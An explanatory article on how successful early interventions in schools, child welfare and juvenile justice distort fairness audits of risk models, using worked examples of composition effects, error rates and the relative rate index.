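# How Early Interventions Change Fairness Measurements for Protected Groups

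## How early-intervention systems work and how their fairness is measured

Schools, hospitals, child-welfare agencies, employment services and courts use predictive models to find people at high risk of a bad outcome so they can act before it happens. These actions, such as tutoring, home visits, medical treatment or diversion from court, are called early interventions. Because places are limited and mistakes do harm, agencies and outside critics check whether the systems are fair to protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as race or sex, that raises legal or moral concerns about unfair treatment. They usually compare groups using the outcomes in the agency's records. But a successful intervention changes those outcomes, so if it reaches one group more than another, the comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion about which group is treated worse.

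In an invented example, 100 boys and 100 girls at a school sit an exam with a pass mark of 50. In the first year nobody gets extra help. Twenty boys and twenty girls fail and go into a resit class, where each sex has an average mark of 40. A model had predicted that 25 pupils of each sex would probably fail, and 15 of each 25 did. The next year's intake is identical, but the school now offers tutoring to the pupils the model picks out. The tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys come. It enables twelve boys to pass who would otherwise have failed with an average mark of 44, so eight boys fail instead of twenty. Yet the average mark of boys in the resit class drops to 34, because the twelve who avoided it were the closest to the pass mark. Only 3 of the 25 boys the model picked out failed, so the model appears to raise false alarms about boys. The clash with sports practice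 comes from *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020), in which every pupil who gets tutoring passes.

No boy in this school did worse because of the tutoring, but a head teacher who saw only the resit average and the false alarms might cancel it.

### The path of a case

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's education department launched in 2012, is a typical early-intervention system. The department assembles more than 40 features for each public-school pupil in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, family income, race and school size. A model uses these to compute a risk score, in this case an estimate of how likely the pupil is to finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system on nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public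 Schools*.

A threshold then turns the score into a flag, the model's binary signal that a case is high risk. The threshold may reflect the budget (if a school can tutor 25 pupils, the model flags the 25 with the highest risk) or a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Wisconsin uses two cut-offs. Schools see a colour beside each name, as Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high.

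A flag has no effect until someone acts on it. In Wisconsin that person is mostly a school counselor sorting the new ninth grade. Counselors choose whether to log on, and the department recommends but does not require that they start with high-risk students. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large employment-service pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored the tool's recommendations. Two groups can therefore be flagged at equal rates but helped at very different rates. A missing flag can matter more, because often nobody checks on people who aren't flagged. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of early warning at an Ontario college, describes a composite student who is struggling with coursework in his third language. The model rates him low-risk because earlier international students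 finished at high rates, and his advisor doesn't hear of him until he fails to register for the next term.

The intervention that follows may or may not work. For Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues estimate that assignment to a higher-risk category raised the chance of on-time graduation by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the data are consistent with no effect. If the intervention changed nothing, it could not have distorted the later figures in the way the tutoring did.

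Then someone records an outcome, and the intervention can affect what gets recorded. When someone reports a concern to a child-welfare hotline, for example, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call for investigation, and the county later looks for a bad outcome. Some earlier tools predicted whether the child would go into foster care, but the county can observe that outcome only for families under investigation. Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Instead of foster care placement, they used a new referral within six months as the outcome, because the county can observe it whether or not it investigated.

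The record has two further uses, auditing and retraining the model. In an audit, an analyst compares the flags with the observed outcomes (what happened and was recorded, after any intervention) and then compares the results across groups. In retraining, engineers refit the model to newer records. Both uses treat the record as evidence of how risky people were, although it also reflects what the agency did for them.

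### Error measures and fairness criteria

The first-year results for the boys fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 true positives | 10 false positives | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Three measures use the columns, which group pupils by whether they failed or passed. The true positive rate is the share of failing pupils whom the model flagged, 15 of 20 or 75%. The false negative rate is the share of failing pupils whom it missed, 5 of 20 or 25%. These two rates always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of passing pupils whom the model flagged, 10 of 80 or 12.5%.

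The predictive values are calculated along the rows, which group pupils by whether they were flagged. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged pupils who failed, 15 of 25 or 60%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged pupils who passed, 70 of 75 or about 93%. An auditor also needs the base rate, the share of the group with the bad outcome, which is 20% here.

"Positive" means the bad outcome throughout, as is common in risk assessment. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that switching this convention often causes confusion. At the Ontario college, the positive class is success, so McConvey and colleagues count a struggling student who never reaches an advisor's list as a false positive. In the table above, that student would be a false negative.

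The harm an error does depends on the action the flag triggers. A false positive for tutoring wastes a place and may leave a pupil feeling singled out, while one at sentencing may lead to a harsher penalty. The same score can also be used for opposite policies. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, describe employment services that predict long-term unemployment. One office gives training to the people at highest risk, while another withholds it from them because it considers them hopeless.

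Most group fairness criteria require one or more of these quantities to be equal across groups. Here, Ŷ = 1 means a flag, Y = 1 means the bad outcome, and A is the group.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal flag rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the same for every group. Outcomes play no part in it.
- Equalized odds requires equal error rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, A) is the same for every group, both among people who had the bad outcome and among people who did not. The definition comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and a flag that always matches the outcome satisfies it automatically.
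- Predictive parity requires equal predictive values. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, states it for the positive value alone: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) is the same for every group.

The criteria conflict when base rates differ. Chouldechova shows this with an identity that follows from the table. If p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

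FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the boys, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.125, which matches their false positive rate. A group with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but a base rate of 40% must have a false positive rate of 33%. Tuning the model cannot remove this difference unless one of the other quantities changes. Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. COMPAS came close to predictive parity there, but its error rates differed widely between the two groups.

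This is usually taught as a fact about groups that differ to begin with. In the school, boys and girls had equal base rates in the first year, and the tutoring then made them diverge, to 8% and 20%. An auditor who takes the second-year base rates as given is therefore measuring the effect of the tutoring as well as the model's behaviour.

### Outcomes with and without the intervention

To separate the two, statisticians give each person a pair of outcomes. The untreated outcome, Y0, is what would happen without the intervention. The treated outcome, Y1, is what would happen with it. If T = 1 marks the people who receive the intervention, the observed outcome is

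Y = T × Y1 + (1 − T) × Y0.

A boy who goes to tutoring and passes has Y1 = 0. His Y0 might be 1, in which case the tutoring kept him from failing, or 0, in which case he would have passed anyway. Nobody can observe his Y0, because he cannot sit the same exam in the same year both with and without a tutor. Liu and colleagues call this by its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and more data or a better model does not solve it. The treatment effect is the difference between Y1 and Y0 averaged over a group, which is the change in the chance of the bad outcome that the intervention causes. Analysts can estimate it by comparing people who did and did not get the intervention, but only under assumptions about how the agency chose who received it.

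A simulation by Coston and colleagues shows how much the base rate depends on which outcome one counts. They generated the data, so they knew each case's outcome both with and without treatment. Among 100,000 artificial cases, the base rate was 40% if no one was treated, 4% if everyone was, and 17% as observed, with a little over half of the cases treated. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but 71% of one group received it and 40% of the other. The observed outcomes would therefore make the more heavily treated group look safer, even though both groups had the same risk without treatment.

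The same ambiguity affects fairness criteria that depend on outcomes. A system has observed parity if groups are equal on a measure computed from observed outcomes, and counterfactual parity if they are equal on the same measure computed from untreated outcomes. It can have either without the other. Demographic parity does not have this ambiguity because it ignores outcomes, but it also does not measure whether the flags were right.

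A performative prediction is one whose use changes the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so make itself wrong. Some performative predictions are self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and gets the click. Others are self-defeating, as when a report of light traffic draws drivers to the road and fills it. An early-warning flag is meant to be self-defeating. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that if a model correctly identifies high-risk pupils and the school then helps them, the pupils do well and the correct predictions look inaccurate. They study the case in which a prediction changes a person's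 outcome but not their features. This suits a school reasonably well, since a flag can affect whether a pupil graduates but not last year's test scores. Standard machine learning assumes that predictions do not change what they predict. When they do, retraining is not a simple fix, because each new model changes the data again, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that predictors can also fail, once in use, the fairness criteria they met in training.

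### Three meanings of "worse"

An audit's finding that a group's outcomes got worse after an intervention can mean that the group's members are worse off, that the average for its remaining cases is worse, or that the model's error measures for the group are worse. Each is calculated with a different denominator, and in the tutoring example they give different results.

Judging whether a group's members are worse off requires counting everyone in the group, including people the model never flagged and people whose cases have closed. The outcome gap compares groups on this basis. It is the difference between groups in the share of all their members who have the bad outcome. In the school's second year, the gap is 12 percentage points in the boys' favour. In the Swiss records that Zezulka and Genin analyse, 43.6% of unemployed women and 39.7% of unemployed men became long-term unemployed, a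 gap of 3.9 points. Interventions can cause real harm. Liu and colleagues note that closer surveillance of defendants on supervised release can produce more technical violations of its conditions, and so worse outcomes. However, a rise in bad outcomes over time does not establish that an intervention caused harm. If the exam had been harder in the second year, more boys might have failed than before even though tutoring helped them. Isolating the effect of tutoring requires a comparison with what would have happened that same year without it.

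The average of the remaining cases covers only the cases still counted when someone measures the later outcome, after interventions have closed or prevented others. In the school, these are the pupils in the resit class. The boys' average there fell from 40 to 34 although no boy scored lower. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average that comes from a change in which cases are counted. A composition effect can also raise the average when results have got worse. Suppose a bad tutor had instead pushed ten more boys just below the line, each with a mark of 48. The resit class would have grown to thirty boys, and their average would have risen to about 43.

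The error measures describe how well flags match outcomes. The boys' positive predictive value fell from 60% to 12%, while the girls' stayed at 60%, although the model flagged the same kinds of pupil in both years. The flagged girls have a real complaint, because 15 of them failed with no tutoring, but the model's error measures for girls did not change. Read as a fairness finding, the fall in the boys' value would instead suggest that the system burdens boys with needless flags.

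Improvements in error measures warrant the same suspicion. McConvey and colleagues applied six methods of adjusting a model's outputs for fairness to 168,550 student records. The methods shifted disparities between groups but didn't consistently reduce them. Two of them, as implemented, favoured groups that were already ahead, because they used small group size as the sign of disadvantage.

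## Tracing how an intervention changes the cases that remain

In the school, the boys' resit average fell because tutoring took the strongest pupils out of the resit class. Rates change in the same way, and a short formula gives the direction and size of the change.

Suppose that a share r of a group would have the bad outcome if nobody intervened, and that an intervention takes a share q of the group out of the pool of cases. Let m be the average risk of the people who leave, again without the intervention. For each person in the original group there were r bad outcomes to come, and the people who leave account for qm of them. That leaves r − qm, spread over the 1 − q who stay:

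remaining rate = (r − qm) / (1 − q).

Subtracting the original rate r gives the composition effect:

change in rate = q / (1 − q) × (r − m).

Since q / (1 − q) is positive, the remaining rate rises exactly when m is below r, meaning that the people who leave had below-average risk. The size of the change also scales with this factor, which is 0.11 if a tenth of the group leaves, 1 if half does and 9 if nine-tenths do. An intervention that closes most cases can therefore change the rate a lot even when the people it removes had only slightly below-average risk. This assumes that the people who stay keep the risk they had before.

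### Three examples

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 400 have a 10% risk of a bad outcome, 400 have a 30% risk and 200 have a 60% risk. Without intervention, 40 + 120 + 120 = 280 people have the bad outcome, a rate of 28%. If an agency takes 300 of the lowest-risk people into a programme and all of them do well, it prevents 30 bad outcomes, but the rate among the other 700 people is 250 in 700, or 35.7%. If the agency instead takes 150 of the highest-risk people and all of them do well, the rate among the remaining 850 is 22.4%.

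| | No intervention | 300 low-risk people leave | 150 high-risk people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| People remaining | 1,000 | 700 | 850 |
| Bad outcomes among them | 280 | 250 | 190 |
| Remaining rate | 28% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
| Rate among all 1,000 | 28% | 25% | 19% |

Both programmes succeed completely, and the remaining rate moves in opposite directions only because the programmes reach different people. The remaining rate does not depend on whether a programme succeeds, because it leaves out the participants. If the programme for low-risk people had done nothing, 30 of its participants would have had the bad outcome and the total would have stayed at 280. If it had doubled their risk, the total would have been 310. The remaining rate would have been 35.7% in both cases.

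Guesses about m based on a system's design are easily wrong. A model may flag the people at highest risk, but those who leave the pool are often the ones the intervention works for, and they may be the easiest cases among those flagged, like the tutored boys who passed.

In the third example, which concerns the seriousness of cases, 60 of 100 first incidents are mild and 40 are severe. One in ten of the mild incidents and half of the severe ones lead to something serious later, for a total of 6 + 20 = 26 serious cases. An early intervention then prevents 50 of the mild incidents. The remaining 50, 10 mild and 40 severe, lead to 1 + 20 = 21 serious cases, so the serious share rises from 26% to 42% even though the number of serious cases falls by five. In *Youth Justice Insights*, New Zealand's ministry for children, Oranga Tamariki, examined a similar question about whether youth offending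 was becoming more serious. Between 2010 and 2018, offending rates fell by 55% among children aged 10 to 13 and by 58% among those aged 14 to 16. The ministry answered the question using counts, which showed that offending had fallen at every level of seriousness and that there were fewer highly serious offences than a decade before.

A second group of 1,000 people with the same mix of risks, whom the agency leaves alone, would keep its rate of 28%. Among the remaining cases, the group that got the low-risk programme appears 7.7 percentage points worse off than the group that got nothing. Among all 1,000 people in each group, it is 3 points better off, at 25% against 28%. For the incidents, the rates are 42% against 26% among the remaining cases, and 21 against 26 per hundred among everyone who started. Counting the whole starting group avoids this distortion because the intervention cannot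 change a denominator that the analyst fixed beforehand.

Tracing these changes requires the agency to keep track of people after they leave. If an intervention prevents an incident altogether, there may be no record to count, so the starting group has to be everyone who could have had an incident, such as all the children in the district.

An auditor can also use the formula to work out how much of a change comes from composition. If the remaining rate in the low-risk example had risen 12 points to 40%, composition would explain 7.7 of those points, and the other 4.3 would need a different explanation. The value of m is hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened to treated people without the treatment. This kind of selection also changes a model's error rates and, if engineers retrain on the remaining cases, the model itself.

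### Selection in mixed populations

Demographers described these effects long before anyone audited a predictive model for fairness. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, studied groups whose members leave over time, whether by dying, marrying, finding work or, for released prisoners, reoffending. Their main quantity is the hazard rate, the rate at which people still in the group leave it at a given moment. If a group mixes two types of people with hazard rates μ1 and μ2, and π is the share of those still present who belong to type 1, the observed rate is

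μ = π × μ1 + (1 − π) × μ2.

The riskier type leaves faster, so the observed rate moves towards the safer type's rate even if neither type changes. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's numerical cases, four-fifths of the group have a hazard rate of 0.06 and the rest have 0.01. The observed rate starts at 0.05 and drops to about 0.014 after 75 units of time. Reoffending among released prisoners also declines with time since release. Vaupel and Yashin point out that this could happen without any prisoner becoming less likely to reoffend, if some had reformed at the outset and others never would. They offer this only as a possibility, but Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) present it as the true explanation in *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data*.

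When the riskiest people leave first, m is above r and the remaining group looks better than it should. But Vaupel and Yashin also list cases in which an improvement makes the remaining group look worse. In one, half of a population is frail and half robust, and medicine halves everyone's death rate before the age of 24. With their numbers, the observed death rate at 24 then rises from about 0.051 to 0.057 a year, because more frail people live to that age. Nobody's risk has gone up at any age, yet doctors who treat adults seem to be doing worse. Similarly, if a school programme keeps struggling pupils from dropping out, more of them reach the final year, and the average final-year mark may fall.

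Selection can even reverse a comparison between two groups. If a disadvantaged population loses its frail members early, the survivors are mostly robust, and its death rate at older ages can fall below that of the advantaged population. Selection also affects randomised trials, because groups that are identical at the start stop being comparable once the treatment affects who stays. Vaupel and Yashin show that a treatment with a constant benefit for frail patients can seem to wear off because few frail patients are left in either group.

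### The relative rate index

Diversion from juvenile court is an early intervention that mostly removes minor cases. The United States measures racial disparity in juvenile justice with the relative rate index, which is susceptible to the composition effect. The index is the rate of an event, such as arrest or confinement, for a minority group divided by the rate for white youth, so 1.00 means parity. The federal Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP) has states calculate it for each stage of the system, from arrest to confinement.

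The denominator is normally the number of cases at the preceding stage. OJJDP's *Data Needed to Measure Disparity* describes it as "the stage that feeds the numerator". Analysts count referrals to court per arrest, petitions (formal charges) per referral, findings of delinquency (the juvenile equivalent of a conviction) per petition, and confinements per finding. In OJJDP's *DMC Technical Assistance Manual*, the official guide to the index, Feyerherm, Snyder and Villarruel give real counts from one state, which the table below converts into rates. The last column instead divides the count at every stage by the whole youth population.

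| Stage | Counted per | White rate | Black rate | Relative rate index | Ratio per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 1,000 youth | 63.6 | 188.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Referral to court | 100 arrests | 31.8 | 36.5 | 1.15 | 3.40 |
| Diversion | 100 referrals | 16.2 | 8.8 | 0.55 | 1.86 |
| Petition | 100 referrals | 67.2 | 73.1 | 1.09 | 3.70 |
| Finding of delinquency | 100 petitions | 69.6 | 62.3 | 0.90 | 3.31 |
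| Secure confinement | 100 findings | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.86 | 6.15 |

Among youth whom a court had found delinquent, Black youth were 1.86 times as likely as white youth to go into secure confinement. Among all youth in the state, they were 6.15 times as likely. Both figures are correct. The second is the product of the Black-to-white ratios at each stage from arrest through confinement, excluding diversion because it takes youth off that path.

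Whether to use a population denominator depends on the question. Black youth in this state received 1.86 times as many diversions per head as white youth, but about half as many per referral. Their per-head figure was higher only because the police and others referred them to court at a much higher rate. Access to an intervention is best measured among the people who were eligible for it, and a group's final outcomes among everyone in the group before the intervention began.

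The stage-by-stage index replaced an older measure that also had faults. The older measure compared a group's share of the cases at each stage with its share of the population. According to UNC School of Government's *Race and Ethnicity in Juvenile Justice*, Black youth in North Carolina are 24.4% of the young population and 74.4% of those committed to the most secure facilities. Such figures show how large the disparity is but reveal little about where it arises, and census undercounts of minority groups inflated them. The newer index avoids both problems after the arrest stage, and it does not require agencies to track each young person through the system, which many lack the records to do.

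OJJDP reasons that the ratio at a stage isolates what that stage adds to the total disparity. This is true only if the cases that reach the stage are alike in both groups, and earlier diversion can make them different. Suppose each group has 100 first incidents, and a county starts diverting minor offences before arrest, but only in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The programme diverts 50 mild incidents involving Black youth, none of which leads to anything serious, so Black arrests fall from 100 to 50. Of those 50 arrests, 21 (42%) lead to a serious case, against 26% for white youth. The ratio at that stage is therefore 1.62, and an analyst would start looking for bias there. Measured from all 100 incidents in each group, the ratio is 21 to 26, or 0.81. Each later stage draws its cases from the one before, so the changed mix also affects the ratios for petitions, findings and confinement.

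Parts of Iowa have tried something similar. According to The Sentencing Project's *Protect and Redirect*, police in Johnson County arrested 57 Black and 11 white youths for disorderly conduct in 2012, and local leaders set up a diversion programme for that offence. Pre-charge diversion across the state served nearly 1,400 young people between 2015 and 2022, more of them Black than white. Of those diverted, 11% reoffended, compared with 30% of youth whose low-level cases went through the courts. That gap suggests the programmes took the lower-risk cases, though they may also have reduced reoffending. If they did take the lower-risk cases, the index for Black youth at later stages could rise in these counties even if no court treated anyone more harshly.

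### Which young people are diverted

The national pattern is the opposite of Iowa's. According to The Sentencing Project, American juvenile courts diverted 50% of cases involving white youth in 2020, 39% of those involving Black youth and 38% of those involving Tribal youth. Differences in offence do not seem to explain these gaps. The Sentencing Project's *Diversion* found gaps between Black and white youth within every major offence category in 2019, although these categories are broad. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Increase Successful Diversion for Youth of Color* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about youth with similar case histories. Nobody collects national data on diversion before arrest, so the full gap could be larger or smaller.

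Expanding diversion can widen the racial gap. Kentucky made diversion the presumed response to misdemeanours in 2014, and white youth at first benefited far more than Black youth. Many Black families never responded to the form letter offering diversion, and prosecutors and judges overrode recommendations for diversion more often when the youth was Black. When court staff began telephoning families instead, the share of youth who failed to appear fell by 40% overall and by 46% among Black youth.

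We therefore cannot assume that composition explains why Black youth fare worse at later stages. On its own, it would tend to hide part of the gap. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have the mix of risks used earlier, and courts divert the 500 lowest-risk white youth and the 400 lowest-risk Black youth, all of whom then do well. Among the remaining cases, 42% of white youth and 40% of Black youth have the bad outcome, so white youth look slightly worse off. Among all youth, including those diverted, the figures are 21% and 24%, so Black youth are worse off. The same reversal will occur whenever two groups start with the same mix of risks, courts divert the safest cases first, and diversion prevents the bad outcome.

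### Evidence from Utah and Georgia

Court records from Utah come close to this situation. *Disproportionate Minority Contact (DMC) Diversion Assessment* (Hickert, Becker and Butters, 2011) examined referrals to juvenile court in three counties. It set aside cases that written rules or local practice would normally exclude from diversion, such as felonies. Courts diverted 66% of the remaining cases involving white youth and 62% of those involving minority youth. Within twelve months, 35% of the diverted youth had a new referral, compared with 59% of those not diverted. The diverted youth also had shorter records and less serious charges, so m was probably below r. The study can't show how far below, because courts did not assign diversion at random and diversion itself may have prevented some new referrals.

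In the remaining cases, which were eligible for diversion but went to court anyway, there was hardly any ethnic gap, with 59% of white youth and 61% of Hispanic youth referred again. Among diverted youth, the figures were 34% and 39%. In the two sets of cases combined, about 42% of white youth and 47% of Hispanic youth were referred again. An auditor who looked only at the court cases would have found a gap of two points instead of five.

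Controlling for an earlier decision in a regression can hide a disparity in that decision, just as the choice of denominator can. When Hickert and colleagues controlled for record, offence and whether a young person was already in detention at intake, minority status had no statistically significant relation to diversion. But courts almost never diverted anyone in detention, and police had detained 9% of minority youth and 6% of white youth. Among felony cases in Salt Lake County, 57% of minority youth and 25% of white youth were in detention at intake. When the model left out detention, minority youth had 10% lower odds of diversion. Detention therefore belongs in the model when the question is about the court's own decisions, but not when it is about the system as a whole.

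The closest measurement of the whole path from population to confinement comes from Georgia. *A Life Table Approach to Estimating Disproportionate Minority Contact* (Shannon and Hauer, 2017) adapts a method demographers use to follow a population from birth to death. Its counts for 2008 to 2010 give Black-to-white ratios of 2.36 at arrest or referral, 1.34 at petition, 1.01 at the finding of delinquency and 1.38 at confinement. Dividing confinements by the starting population gives 987 per 100,000 Black youth and 225 per 100,000 white youth, a ratio of 4.4. The life table gives 303 and 86, a ratio of 3.5, because its formula turns each stage's rate M into M / (1 + M), which shrinks high rates most. In the paper's decomposition, just over half of the disparity between Black and white youth arises at arrest or referral.

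Hispanic youth in Georgia entered the system at 0.62 times the white rate, but once in it they faced petitions at 1.64 times the white rate. Per head, they were confined about as often as white youth, at a ratio of 1.07. This pattern would appear if police dealt informally with minor cases involving Hispanic youth, so that only the serious ones reached a prosecutor. It would also appear if prosecutors were harsher towards them, or if police recorded some Hispanic youth as white at arrest, a problem that Feyerherm and colleagues warn about. Shannon and Hauer cannot distinguish between these explanations because their data are totals that don't follow individuals or include the seriousness of the offence.

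Researchers disagree about how filtering affects disparities at later stages. Some expect disparities to shrink, partly because officials see the white youth who get that far as especially culpable. Others expect them to grow, because the remaining cases are legally so similar that officials fall back on stereotypes. Both theories concern how officials judge the remaining cases, and testing either one properly requires knowing how the mix of cases has changed.

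### When composition is the wrong explanation

Agencies have a motive to blame bad figures on a change in the mix of cases. In England and Wales, the share of young offenders who reoffended within a year rose to 35.8% after a large rise in diversion. John Drew, then head of the Youth Justice Board, which oversees youth justice there, told CYP Now, in *Youth offending levels on the slide*, that fewer children were in the system and those left were harder to turn around. Bateman and Wigzell tested this explanation, which had become the accepted view, in *Exploring Recent Trends in Youth Justice Reconvictions* and found that the reoffending data did not follow the pattern it predicts.

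Later figures also count against the explanation that diversion simply kept removing the lowest-risk children, which should have raised the reoffending rate. The Youth Justice Board's *Youth Justice Statistics 2022/23* records the first rise in that rate for eight years, to a level that was still the second lowest in the series, and the first annual rise in the sentencing of children for ten years. So for most of a decade, courts were sentencing fewer children and the reoffending rate was not rising. Either the children who left were not the lowest-risk ones, or something else was reducing reoffending among those who stayed.

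An analyst can test whether a change in the mix of cases explains a rise in the average reoffending rate by comparing children with the same offence and the same record. If the change in mix fully explains the rise, the rate among these children should stay flat. The same check works for a gap between groups. When the Youth Justice Board took account of offence type, local deprivation, practitioners' assessments of risk and the previous sentence or other disposal, children from Black and Mixed heritage backgrounds still reoffended at higher rates than expected compared with white children. These recorded differences therefore do not explain the whole gap, although unrecorded differences or heavier policing of some children might explain the rest.

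## Working out what a successful intervention does to error rates

An intervention can distort an audit even when every case is counted, because it changes some of the outcomes that auditors compare with the flags.

In the original version of the tutoring example, by Coston and colleagues, the model flags exactly the pupils who will fail without a tutor. Suppose it flags 20 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls, and the tutored boys all pass but the flagged girls all fail. An auditor would then calculate a false positive rate of 20% for boys and zero for girls, even though the model made no mistakes about either group.

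In a second classroom, the tutoring takes place at lunchtime and both sexes attend, but the tutor is good only at preparing boys. The teachers don't know this and assign pupils to the tutor regardless of sex. The false positive rate is again higher for boys. Equal access to help therefore does not make the audit reliable if the help works better for one group.

### A worked example

The same thing happens with a model that makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, including 200 who would have a bad outcome without help. In each group, the model flags 160 of these 200 and 80 of the other 800. An agency then helps the flagged people in group B only and prevents 120 of their 160 bad outcomes.

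| | Group A (no help) | Group B (flagged people helped) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 80 | 200 |
| False negatives | 40 | 40 |
| True negatives | 720 | 720 |
| Share with the bad outcome | 20% | 8% |
| Flag rate | 24% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 21.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 94.7% | 94.7% |

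The groups started out identical, so the column for group A also shows what group B would have looked like without help. The only difference is that 120 people in group B have moved from the first row to the second, because the model flagged them and the bad outcome then did not happen.

The positive predictive value falls because the same 240 people are flagged but only 40 of them have the bad outcome, instead of 160. It falls by three-quarters, the share of the flagged group's bad outcomes that the help prevented.

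The true positive rate falls from 160 in 200 to 40 in 80 because the 120 people drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. The model still misses the same 40 people. They got no help, so they now make up half of the bad outcomes in group B instead of a fifth.

The false positive rate rises from 80 in 800 to 200 in 920 because the 120 people are added to both the numerator and the denominator. The negative predictive value stays the same because it covers only unflagged people, whom the intervention didn't affect. The flag rate also stays the same because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

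An auditor who saw only these results would report that the model misses half of the people in group B who need help, and wrongly flags people in the group who don't at more than twice the rate for group A. If the agency responded by flagging fewer people in group B, fewer of them would receive a programme that had cut the group's bad outcomes by 60%. The measured error rates get worse as the programme becomes more effective. If the programme prevented only 40 of the 160 bad outcomes, the true positive rate would be 75% and the false positive rate 14.3%. If it prevented all 160, the true positive rate would be zero.

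The distortion can also lead an audit to find a model fair when it discriminates against one group, as Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) warn in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*. Suppose the model had been much worse for group A, flagging only 100 of the 200 people at risk and 174 of the other 800. With nobody in group A getting help, its true positive rate would be 50% and its false positive rate 21.8%, almost exactly the same as group B's after the intervention. The audit would find equalized odds, even though the model flagged 80% of the people who needed help in group B and only half of those in group A.

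### Risk scores

The same problem affects models that give a probability instead of a flag. Such a model is calibrated if the bad outcome happens to 30% of the people with a score of 30%, and likewise for every other score. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, measure miscalibration in a group as the average of the outcome minus the score. If the group gets an effective treatment, a model that correctly predicted its risk without treatment has a negative figure and appears to overestimate the risk. They call this "treatment-induced bias". In the example, suppose the model gives flagged people a score of 66.7% and everyone else 5.3%, which are the true risks without help. The average score in group B is 20%, but 8% have the bad outcome, so the model appears to overestimate risk by 12 percentage points, which is the size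 of the programme's effect.

Coston and colleagues found this pattern in the Allegheny County child-welfare records. They trained a model to estimate the chance of a new referral if the county did not investigate, and checked its calibration separately for Black and white families. Calibration appeared to differ by race when measured against the recorded outcomes. The county had been more likely to investigate Black families' cases, and investigation reduced the risk of a new referral. Once the researchers adjusted for the effect of investigation, the model was well calibrated for both groups. The adjustment assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the call workers' decisions and the risk of a new referral, which nobody can test. Base rates and error rates in these data were balanced by race, so an auditor who checked only those would have found nothing unusual.

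### Help for unflagged people, and help that does harm

So far, only flagged people have received help, and it has benefited them. The table below varies who receives help in group B and how it affects them. The last row shows a fall in risk that the agency did not cause.

| What happens in group B | Bad outcomes | Flag rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
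|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 24% | 80% | 10% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| Help prevents 120 bad outcomes among flagged people | 8% | 24% | 50% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 94.7% |
| Help prevents 30 bad outcomes among unflagged people | 17% | 24% | 94.1% | 9.6% | 66.7% | 98.7% |
| A harmful programme causes 40 bad outcomes among flagged people | 24% | 24% | 83.3% | 5.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| The cause of the bad outcome becomes rarer | 8% | 15.6% | 80% | 10% | 41.0% | 98.1% |

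In the third row, teachers might have noticed struggling pupils whom the model missed and helped most of them avoid a bad outcome. The model then appears to catch 94% of the people at risk, although it still flags only 160 of the original 200.

The fourth row is more worrying because the programme harms 40 people who would have been fine, yet every measure that changes improves. The harm turns the model's false alarms into correct predictions, so an agency that judged the system by its accuracy would keep it.

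van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general version of this. They use the AUC, a common summary of accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. For a yes-or-no flag, it equals half of (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate). In the table, it starts at 0.85, falls to 0.64 when the programme helps flagged people, and rises to 0.89 when it harms them.

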